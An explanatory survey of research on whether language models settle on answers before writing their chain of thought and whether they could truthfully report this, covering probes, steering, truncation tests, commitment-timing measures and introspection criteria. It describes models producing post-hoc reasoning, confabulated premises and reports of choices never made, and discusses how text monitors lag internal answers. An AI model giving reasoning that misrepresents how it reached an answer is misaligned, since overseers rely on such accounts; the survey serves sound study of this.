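# Whether language models know that their answer preceded their stated reasoning

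## What it means to know that the answer came first

Large language models produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Many of them write out steps before they answer a question. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it often improves the answer. Since about 2023, however, experiments have given reason to doubt that it records how the model reached its answer. In many cases the model seems to have its answer before it writes the first step, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. A separate and harder question is whether the model has any access to this order of events, so that it could truthfully say the answer came first.

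In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small open models whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. The prompt offers yes and no as options and ends with "Let's think step by step:". A typical chain of thought would look like an inference and run roughly like this: Mbappé plays football, footballers sometimes tackle with their studs showing, so the sentence is plausible. Yet after the model has read the prompt and before it writes a word, a simple classifier that uses only the model's internal numbers can predict its answer with fair to high reliability on questions of this type. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found much the same in models trained to reason at length, which had to decide whether to call a software tool.

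Settling on an answer before explaining it is a problem only when the explanation is taken as an account of how the answer was reached. Some questions are easy enough to settle at once, as *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) points out, and a football fan would also know the answer to an easy football question before explaining it.

### How a model writes, and how to look inside

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) studied the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, in which the list has 5,120 entries and the stack has 64 layers. Each layer reads the list, adds something to it and passes the result to the next layer. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers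 inside the model at any point are its activations. Layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse. At the top of the stack, the model produces a score for every possible next token. Software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the draw.

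A chain of thought is generated in the same way as all other output, and once written it becomes input for whatever follows. It is not a transcript of something that happened elsewhere. A decision that forms at the colon can reach a later sentence only through the words in between or through attention heads that read the earlier activations.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact off the activations. Cox and colleagues used about the simplest kind there is. They recorded the activations at the colon for 500 training questions, averaged the ones that went on to end in "yes", averaged the ones that went on to end in "no", and subtracted:

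$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result is a direction $w$ in the space of activations. For a new question, the more closely the activations at the colon align with $w$, the more likely a "yes" is.

Steering uses the same direction to write instead of read. While the model generates its text, the researcher adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations $x$ at each token:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

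A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". On a sentence about Lionel Messi, one model gave a true premise and the right answer without steering. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the matching conclusion. A probe alone shows only that the information can be read from the model. Steering tests whether the direction affects the model's behavior, provided that an equally strong push in an unrelated direction has less effect. When the added direction represents a concept and the researcher then asks the model whether it notices anything, the technique is called concept injection.

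Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that ended in "yes" than to a randomly chosen one that ended in "no", with ties counting as half. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly gets 1.0. Unlike the percentage of correct calls, AUROC does not depend on where one draws the line between yes and no. On the sports questions, the best probes for the five models scored between 0.81 and 0.96.

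### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The model knew its answer beforehand" can mean at least four things:

- The answer settled early: nothing the model wrote afterwards was going to change it.
- The model represented the answer early: some state inside it at the colon stood for "plausible".
- The model represents the fact that it had settled early.
- The model can say so.

Each of these can be true while the next one is false.

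Suppose a model would answer "yes" to the Mbappé question whatever steps it wrote, but only connects the player with the tackle when it reaches the last line. Someone could safely have predicted "yes" at the colon, even though the model did not yet represent the answer there. Something like this may happen on another task in the same experiments, in which the model works out the order of, say, three books on a shelf. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most a fifth of their answers, but probes at the colon reached an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.88. This evidence is not conclusive, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and four of the five models got more of these questions right when they reasoned, so the steps had some effect. Still, it shows that whether an answer is settled and whether the model already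 represents it need different tests. Researchers can test the first from behaviour alone. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* describes restarting models from partway through their reasoning and finding that the outcomes hardly varied after the first fifth.

Most of the confusion comes from the step between representing an answer and representing the fact of having settled on it. Cox and colleagues think the probe at the colon finds general concepts, such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", that are active while the model reads the question. It probably doesn't find a state that means "my answer is A". When they translated the probe directions into the model's vocabulary, they got words like "impossible", along with a fair amount of gibberish. But "implausible" is a judgment about a sentence on football, which makes it a first-order state, one about the world or the task. A second-order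 state is about another state of the model, as in "I have settled on implausible".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that one state can vary with another without being *about* it. They draw an analogy with computer programs. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on that description.

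Results from Rubin and colleagues are a good reason not to read too much into a probe. They disturbed the activations of one sentence out of nine and trained a probe to identify which one. In a network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The disturbance left a detectable trace, but few people would say that the untrained network knew about it.

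To know that its answer came before its stated reasoning, a model needs some indication of when it decided, not just that it has decided. By the time it writes its final line, a model has an answer, whether that answer formed just then or two sentences earlier. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a model that decides directly whether to intervene with one that reasons first. In the direct version, a probe can read the decision before any reasoning (AUROC 0.997). In the reasoning version, the decision becomes clearly readable only near the end (0.976). Both versions hold a decision when they answer, so a state that means only "I have settled" would not distinguish them.

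Finally, a model may hold a state that it never puts into words. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations at one of ten positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They found a small group of attention heads that helps select the position and another group, the "gate" heads, that influences whether the model names a position at all. Resetting the gate heads could suppress the report even while the other heads were supplying the location. The location of a disturbance is much simpler than the history of a decision, but the pattern carries over, in that a model can have the information when it answers and still answer "none".

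### Why saying so proves little

Models also often describe processes they did not carry out. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini model to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. It was most likely imitating human writers' descriptions of their work, which are common in the training data. A model could just as easily produce "I had already decided" by imitation.

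Experiments on self-report therefore need many trials, including trials on which the right answer is no. Suppose a researcher asks the model after each question whether it had settled before it began to reason. The hit rate $H$ is the share of "yes" replies when it had, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of "yes" replies when it had not. The score d′ (read "d prime") compares them:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

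Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ comes to about 2. With 84% of each, it is zero. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, gives the extreme case of a model that reports a change on every trial: it catches every real change and still gets a d′ of zero, because its replies carry no information. (At exactly 100% the formula would subtract infinity from infinity, so in practice one nudges the rates slightly inward.)

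### When a report counts as introspection

A model can reach a good d′ in several ways, not all of which involve introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a self-report has to meet, and "I had already decided" can be checked against each.

*Accuracy* requires the report to be true, so the answer to the Mbappé question must in fact have settled by the colon.

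*Grounding* requires the model's report to depend on what happened, so that the model would have said something else if it had not settled on its answer early. Lindsey's example of an ungrounded report is a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer (the standard architecture) because it was trained to say so. Similarly, a model trained on enough papers about post-hoc reasoning might say "I had probably decided already" after every question and be right much of the time, without checking how it reached any of its answers.

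*Internality* requires the state to influence the report from inside the model, and not through the model's own written output. Suppose the chain of thought is three lines long and argues only for "yes". A model that rereads it may well infer that the answer came first, but so may any other reader. Comșa and Shanahan accept inference from one's own output as a minimal kind of introspection, and their example is a model that correctly judges from its own prose that its temperature setting is low. Lindsey's stricter requirement, which excludes such inference, seems more useful here because a report based only on the transcript gives an overseer no information that was not already in it.

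*Metacognitive representation* is the hardest criterion to meet and to test. The model must have registered the fact about itself internally, not merely translated a state into words. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then says "love", having recognized nothing until that moment. The report "I had already decided" is somewhat less likely to arise this way. A state that means "plausible" pushes toward the word "plausible", but there is no obvious reason for it to push toward a sentence about timing, so some further step has to come between the state and the report.

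Researchers disagree about what has to happen inside a model for it to know about its own processing. Ferrara requires only that one part of the computation read or use the state of another, even through a simple learned association. Zou and colleagues, who adopt Lindsey's conditions, call the detection of an internal change introspective as long as the report is grounded, internal and not merely a translation. Singh and colleagues require more. They point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold would be reliable but would not monitor anything. They would want the supposed self-monitoring state to generalize as its content suggests, to be used by other processes as information about the model's own processing, and to be separable from whatever cue triggers it.

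That last requirement is hard to meet here because early decisions and easy questions tend to go together. A model that outputs "I had already decided" whenever a question is easy could get a respectable d′ even if its reports depended only on difficulty. To rule this out, a researcher needs easy questions on which the model had not yet decided and hard ones on which it had. Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for metacognitive representations, not a direct demonstration.

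How much this matters depends on what the report is for. A crude detector would be enough to find out when the reasoning came second, as long as it is grounded and internal. But a false report is a lie only if it contradicts the model's own view, and a model that merely relays a signal has no such view.

### From an early answer to an honest report

For a model to know that its answer came before its stated reasoning, the answer has to form early. A trace of when it formed then has to last while the model writes the reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. The model has to base its report on that trace, rather than on the transcript or on human self-descriptions it has learned. It also has to be aware of what the trace records.

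A model that presents its steps as the source of its answer may be right, confabulating or lying. If no answer formed early, the steps may well have produced the answer, in which case the model is right. If an answer did form early, but its trace is gone or nothing in the model reads it, the model is confabulating, which means it gives a false account without being aware that it is false. The model can lie about this only if it still has the trace, can read it and is aware of what it shows.

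## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

In the oldest test of whether an answer is already settled, researchers cut short or damage the reasoning a model has written, then ask for the answer. If the answer stays the same, the missing or damaged text probably did not produce it. This test requires no access to the model's internals.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much a 175-billion-parameter chat model's answers depended on its written reasoning. For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, they collected 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long, and asked for the answer after zero sentences, one, two and so on. On three sets of school-level science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it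 changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the model often did not reach its eventual answer until the last two sentences.

The researchers also planted mistakes in the reasoning. One problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. Another model changed the 24 to 20 partway through. The original model continued from there, got 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The written steps clearly mattered in this case. The eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order under this test as under truncation.

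On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, the answer depended less on the reasoning for easier sums and larger models, probably because a more capable model can answer more questions without writing anything down. Answers can depend heavily on the written reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the text more than on any other set except AQuA.

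Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no separate way to see what happened inside the model. If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is removed, it may have had that answer before it wrote the reasoning, or it may have worked it out from the question only when asked for the answer.

### Reading the answer at the colon

Cox and colleagues looked inside, using the "yes"-minus-"no" direction $w$ described above as their probe. For a new question with activations $x$ at the colon, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

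$$s = \cos(x, w) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the activations point toward "yes", and a score near −1 means they point toward "no". The researchers built one probe per layer and reported the best one, which slightly inflates the results. They also shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

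Besides the sports sentences and the logic puzzles about the order of three objects, the models had to spot anachronisms (a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone) and judge whether an action is socially acceptable. Averaged over the five models, the results of Cox and colleagues come out as follows:

| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed when reasoning is removed | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
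|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.91 | +9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | +9.7 | 6% | 32% |

The probe is close to perfect on tasks where reasoning does not improve accuracy, and weaker on tasks where it does. This pattern does not hold within logical deduction, where the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the best probe.

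The last column is a reason to be careful with the term "pre-committed answer". In that test, another model slightly edited the written reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, the models had a readable answer before they wrote anything and rarely needed the reasoning to reach it, yet they abandoned that answer about two-thirds of the time after the edit. Cox and colleagues say the model holds the early answer "defeasibly", which seems closer to a strong first impression than to a final decision.

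To test whether the probe direction affects the answer, the researchers steered the models along it at increasing strength. As a control, they steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to it. The probe direction flipped more answers than the control in all five models, most clearly in the two largest, where random steering had little effect. In the smaller models, random steering flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the models were so disturbed that they guessed.

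The steered models also wrote different arguments. In one golf tournament question, Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, and the model had to decide whether Ada could have come first. A model steered toward "yes" wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada won. Another model, told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, repeated this correctly and then judged the same statement implausible.

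Cox and colleagues call the golf pattern "confabulation", because the model invents a premise, and the lime pattern "non-entailment", because the conclusion does not follow. In the previous section, "confabulation" meant unknowingly giving a false account of one's own processing. Here, the model that mixes up Mel and Ada makes a false claim about golfers, not about itself. An AI judge sorted 200 of the steered answers and found both faults in 108, only a false premise in 47, and only an invalid conclusion in 40.

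In the steering experiment, the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced the answer directly. This could explain the limes example. The golfers example is harder to explain this way because the push also changed the argument before the answer. Cox and colleagues conclude that the direction exists before the reasoning and affects the answer, but they leave open whether steering changes an actual commitment.

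*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports similar evidence from multiple-choice questions. It describes a direction, found in three model families, that represents, when the model finishes reading each option, its estimate of how correct that option is. Steering with this direction made the models write reasoning in favor of the chosen option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that require step-by-step mathematics.

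### Following the answer through a long chain of thought

The models in these steering experiments write a few sentences before they answer. Models trained to reason at length can write thousands of tokens and may behave differently. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms. Steering changed hardly any answers, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that in such models the answer depends more on the written text.

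Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. At each point in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations. Simple probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that learns which of the tokens so far to give weight to.
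- They cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option at once, which researchers call forced answering.
- A separate language model read only the text so far and judged whether it pointed to a final answer. It could also reply that the text did not yet say.

On MMLU-Redux, a collection of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers summarize this with a performativity rate. It compares how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rises over the course of the reasoning:

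$$\text{performativity} = \left|\, \Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}} \,\right|$$

A value near zero means each new stretch of text adds about as much to the probe's accuracy as to the monitor's. A high value here means the monitor's accuracy is still rising as it reads more text, while the probe's has little left to gain. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap was smaller for GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227), so this model may have had the answer before its text showed it on some hard questions as well.

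In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

Some of the visible deliberation was genuine. The model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization about half as often per step in responses with constant high confidence as in the others. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2. It switched at about the point where the text noted the difference between the versions. Boppana and colleagues did not consistently find such close timing. Whether shifts in the probe and changes of mind in the text tended to occur within a few steps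 of each other varied by model and dataset.

A high performativity rate shows that the text lags behind the answer, which is when a truthful report would be useful. It does not show that the text contains a false statement about the decision. The monitor detects an announced answer, and the text can go through all the options without stating that the model is undecided.

### Putting a time on commitment

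To say that an answer came before something, one needs a time at which it came. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, propose a definition for questions with a fixed set of answers. After each token $t$, they calculate how probable the model would find each answer if it had to continue with one now. For yes-or-no questions, they take the difference of the logarithms:

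$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text up to } t) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text up to } t)$$

A positive $\delta_t$ favors "yes". At $\delta_t = 2$, "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "no", which corresponds to a confidence of 88%. The *answer onset* is the first token at which a simple program could read the answer off the text. The *commitment time* is the first token before the onset at which the favored answer matches the final one, the margin $|\delta_t|$ is at least 2, and the favored answer does not change again before the onset. The *lead* is the distance between them:

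$$\text{lead} = \tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{commit}}$$

Take an invented response in which "yes" appears at token 9:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_t$ | +2.5 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 | +3.9 | +5.0 | "yes" |

Token 1 passes the threshold but does not count, because "no" is ahead at token 2. The commitment time is token 5, and the lead is 9 − 5 = 4 tokens. The dip to 1.8 at token 6 does not change the commitment time, because "yes" is still ahead.

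Zhang and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B, a small model, which filled in a five-line template for tasks such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even. The average lead was 17 to 20 tokens in three versions of this even-or-odd task and 31 tokens in a task that compares two sums. But a few long leads pull these averages up, and the median on the even-or-odd tasks was only about 10. The model also had to write "parity = even" or "parity = odd" on the line just before the verdict. That line already reveals the verdict, so part of the lead is only the gap between writing the answer in one form and writing it in another. In a replication with stricter control of the format, the average leads ranged from 3.5 tokens, hardly longer than the label "Verdict:", to 13.7 tokens.

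The measure tracks the answer the model gives, whether or not that answer is correct. On the comparison task, the model committed early to eight wrong answers, with an average lead of almost 19 tokens.

This definition can be applied only in hindsight, which is its most important feature for self-knowledge. In the standard version of the even-or-odd task, the favored answer switched about four times per response. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that declares the model committed once the margin reaches 2 and the last three readings favor the same answer. The rule identified the eventual answer 52% of the time, which is about chance. Rules that they tuned on other responses were right at least 89% of the time, but in three of the four conditions these rules declared commitment only after about two-thirds or more of the response. In the invented example, nothing about the reading at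 token 1 shows that it will not last. A model that says "I have settled" is partly making a claim about the future, which it could often confirm only later, and only if it still had some record of its earlier leanings.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, use a cruder clock that needs only the model's output. They stop the reasoning every 30 tokens, ask for the answer five times, and record the share $c(t)$ of replies that match the answer the model eventually gave. If the whole reasoning is $T$ tokens long, the latency is the fraction of it that the model has written when at least four of the five replies first match:

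$$\tau_{\text{first}} = \min \{\, t/T : c(t) \ge 0.8 \,\}$$

A 3-billion-parameter model attempted 50 school mathematics problems twice, once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint. The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. Latency alone distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878.

The hint was still in the prompt whenever the researchers interrupted the model, so the model could copy the answer from it. A model that was working through the problem without using the hint could therefore get the same low score, so the score does not show that the model decided at once and made up the reasoning afterwards. Shen and colleagues say that they measure when an answer becomes available and do not claim to recover the internal computation.

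An answer can also settle partway through the reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 20B navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door, and interrupted its reasoning to make it choose a direction. Its preferred move changed about six times on average, and the median decision settled after 49% of the reasoning. Where the text contained an explicit commitment, the preference almost always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. When the researchers moved a passage of reasoning from one decision to another, the forced choice tended to follow the transplanted text. The early reasoning therefore probably contributed to the choice, even though the model settled on it long before stating it.

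### Whether a readable answer is a decision

Most of these methods for timing the answer interrupt the model. Lanham, Shen, Okcu and their colleagues all make it answer early, and Zhang's $\delta_t$ also depends on what the model would say if the answer had to come next. A person who is interrupted and asked for the capital of France will say "Paris" even if they weren't thinking of it. Similarly, a model may compute a forced answer only when asked for it. Boppana and colleagues point out that the model runs a few more times between the interruption and the forced answer, and can draw on everything it has processed so far.

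If a model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning and gives the same final answer, it didn't need the rest of the reasoning to reach that answer. But it may not have decided on the answer before the interruption, so the test doesn't show that there was an earlier decision for it to be aware of. On a recall question, for example, the forced answer would look the same whether the model retrieved the fact at the first token or only when interrupted.

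A probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's activations without interrupting it. But probes have another weakness, which *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) sets out to measure. When a model weighs several candidate answers in its chain of thought, it mentions them by name, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe meant to detect the model's answer may instead detect the name that is about to appear.

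They tested this with puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B has to pick one candidate out of several. They looked at the token just before the model first mentions a wrong candidate, at a point where it has not yet named the right one. From the same activations, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. The probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. Subtracting the guessing rates and comparing the two gives a gap of about 70 percentage points:

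$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was about 58 points.

In Qwen3.5-4B, Han and colleagues' probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, but it was right 39% of the time four tokens before and 86% one token before. To check that the probe could have found an earlier answer, they added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to the activations. Even at a tenth of full strength, this signal raised the probe's accuracy to 32%. A strong earlier signal of the kind they looked for is therefore unlikely, though the model could still store the final answer in some other form.

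They also swapped the activations before one candidate's name for those before another's. The name that followed changed to the new candidate in 70% of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without any swap. Han and colleagues call this test exploratory, and the large effect on the next name is not surprising. Still, it shows that a swap can change what the model writes next without changing its final answer.

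Han and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on MMLU questions. The probe for the final answer beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat it by only 23. The final answer was readable even before the model had referred to any option by its letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not just solving the questions itself. This is some of the best evidence for early answers in a reasoning model, and it comes from researchers who were testing an alternative explanation. The two experiments differed in model, task, kind of probe and positions in the text. Han and colleagues tried to find out which of these explained the opposite results, but some of their probes failed to train.

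The colon that Cox and colleagues examined does not come right before a candidate's name, so this finding does not carry over directly, but a related explanation is possible. If the model's first sentence about the soldier at Iwo Jima will be that iPhones did not exist in 1945, a probe that detects this upcoming sentence will also predict the verdict. Steering does not rule this out, because steering that changes the argument would usually change the conclusion too. The lime example counts against this explanation, since the answer changed while the premises stayed true, but steering may have acted only on the final tokens in that case.

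### When the reasoning does the work

Arithmetic has the clearest cases where the answer does not come first. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with single-digit values. The models wrote out the steps in a fixed format and got nearly all of the problems right. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer to see where each value first became readable.

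The best probe for A in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was right 18% of the time before the reasoning began and almost 100% of the time during it. The probe for B, which takes only one addition to compute, was right about half of the time beforehand, so the model may have started on the easier part. Nine models from several families showed the same pattern, with accuracies for A of 18% to 26% before the reasoning and at least 93% during it. The probes could never clearly read a variable that the problem mentioned but the answer did not require.

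Kudo and colleagues then replaced activations from one problem with activations from another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing activations from the written reasoning often changed the answer, especially when they came from the steps just before it. Replacing activations from the problem statement had little effect. Each step relied mainly on the step that had just supplied the number it needed. For these problems, a model's report that it worked out the answer while writing the reasoning would be accurate.

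The format of the problems favors this result, because the models had to copy three worked examples that spell out each step. Simple probes can also miss information. But the probes and the experiments that replaced activations support the same conclusion. Kudo and colleagues see no conflict with Cox's results. They note that a model can answer questions about sports from general knowledge, and that Cox's probes did worst on logical deduction, where the model has to combine several statements, as it does in Kudo's problems.

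### Which tasks give a model an early answer

The tasks where the answer exists before the reasoning are mostly ones a model can do by recall or quick judgment, such as noticing that an iPhone is out of place in 1945, judging manners, recognizing a historical term and, in the experiments described earlier, choosing whether to call a tool. The answer tends to form during the reasoning on multi-step arithmetic and, for DeepSeek-R1, on graduate-level science questions. The logic puzzles and the grid fall in between.

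How difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs, using the same MMLU questions. The probe for the full model was accurate almost from the start of the reasoning, while the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Together with Lanham and colleagues' results on model size, this suggests that early answers become more common as models improve, because more questions become easy for them.

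In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they checked whether the model had internally reached the answer and whether the text had stated it. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if early answers occurred on easy questions.

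Part of the explanation may be that the measure counts any lag, including one that starts after the model has already worked out the answer in its text. More than half of the mismatches Li and colleagues detected were steps at which the internal signal had stopped changing. They call these "confabulated steps", but the label refers only to timing. The measure also tracks the probability of the *correct* answer, so it can miss an early commitment to a wrong one. Some of the scores are also hard to explain by difficulty. On one set of exam questions, the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters had agreement scores of about 0.9, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.19. The experiments that compare easy and hard questions within one model are better evidence about difficulty.

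Questions in the middle of the range may be the hardest for a model to describe truthfully. In the grid experiment, the typical choice came halfway through the reasoning. "I chose first and explained afterwards" would therefore be false, and "I reasoned until I reached a decision" would leave out the reasoning that followed the choice. An accurate report would have to say when the preference stopped changing, which was usually hundreds of tokens before it appeared in the text.

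## How an earlier decision could reach a later report

When someone asks a transformer language model whether it had settled on its answer before it reasoned, the model still has the earlier text and the numbers that each layer stored while processing that text.

### What a transformer keeps from earlier tokens

In every layer, the attention heads turn each token's residual stream into two shorter lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key works like a label that later tokens can search for, and the value is what they get when they find it. Leaving out a rescaling step, a head in layer $\ell$ computes them for token $t$ as

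$$k_t^{\ell} = W_K^{\ell}\, h_t^{\ell-1}, \qquad v_t^{\ell} = W_V^{\ell}\, h_t^{\ell-1}$$

where $h_t^{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it leaves the layer below, and the model learned the matrices $W$ in training. A later token $s$ produces a query $q_s^{\ell}$ in the same way. The head compares this query with the keys of all tokens so far and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match:

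$$\text{output}_s = \sum_{t \le s} a_{st}\, v_t^{\ell}, \qquad a_{st} = \frac{\exp(q_s^{\ell} \cdot k_t^{\ell} / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le s} \exp(q_s^{\ell} \cdot k_u^{\ell} / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. Software saves the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. If a model represents "plausible" at the colon after the Mbappé question, that state can affect the keys and values there. Attention heads can read this information when the user later asks about the order of events, however much text lies in between.

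But the keys and values of a layer contain only what the layers below it computed. If "plausible" first appears at the colon in layer 40, it enters the keys and values of layer 41, and later tokens can read it only in layer 41 or higher. In a model with 64 layers, that leaves 24 layers to turn it into a report. A state that forms only in the top layer never enters any keys or values, so it can affect later computation only through the choice of the next token. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, treated this as a defect and designed a model in which, unlike in a standard transformer, every layer can read the highest-level representations of earlier tokens.

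Writing more tokens does not get around the limit unless the model puts the state into words. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes hidden computation as moving "up" through the layers or "right" to later tokens. Information returns "down" to the lowest layers only through the written text, which people can read as long as the chain of thought remains interpretable.

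There is direct evidence that a state can reach a later reply through the cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added the direction for a concept to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking whether the model detected anything. When the prompt explained how such detection could work, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Because the text was the same with and without the injection, the difference can only have come through the stored keys and values.

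The layers where the signals appeared are also consistent with this explanation. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64, but the signal for "yes" first appeared at about layer 48 and peaked around layer 60. If a report about a decision needs a similar amount of processing, a decision that first forms at layer 55 would probably come too late to be reported, even though a probe could read it. This is a guess based on one model and one kind of state.

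### A choice that was never made

The text and the model's weights determine everything in the cache, since the only random step is when software draws the next token. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses this to show that a model can report a choice it never made. The study gave two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a different choice from the others. Yet when the models later had to name their choice, their answers were spread across the ten options.

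The models kept to a secret choice when their context contained one. When the prompt stated that their secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov had the software draw an option and put it into the conversation history, the models' later preference matched it about 99% of the time.

This rules out a hidden choice that varies from run to run, but not an early answer that follows from the question. If the Mbappé question pushes a model toward "yes", it does so in every run, and the resulting state can be stored in the cache like any other. Still, Shkolnikov's result means that a model's confident "I had already chosen" is no evidence of an earlier choice, even when the model keeps repeating the claim.

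### When the reasoning has been removed

Some products delete a model's reasoning before the user's next question. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the Claude models that keep reasoning from earlier turns by default include Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and Fable 5. For older Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic's software deletes that reasoning unless the developer changes the setting.

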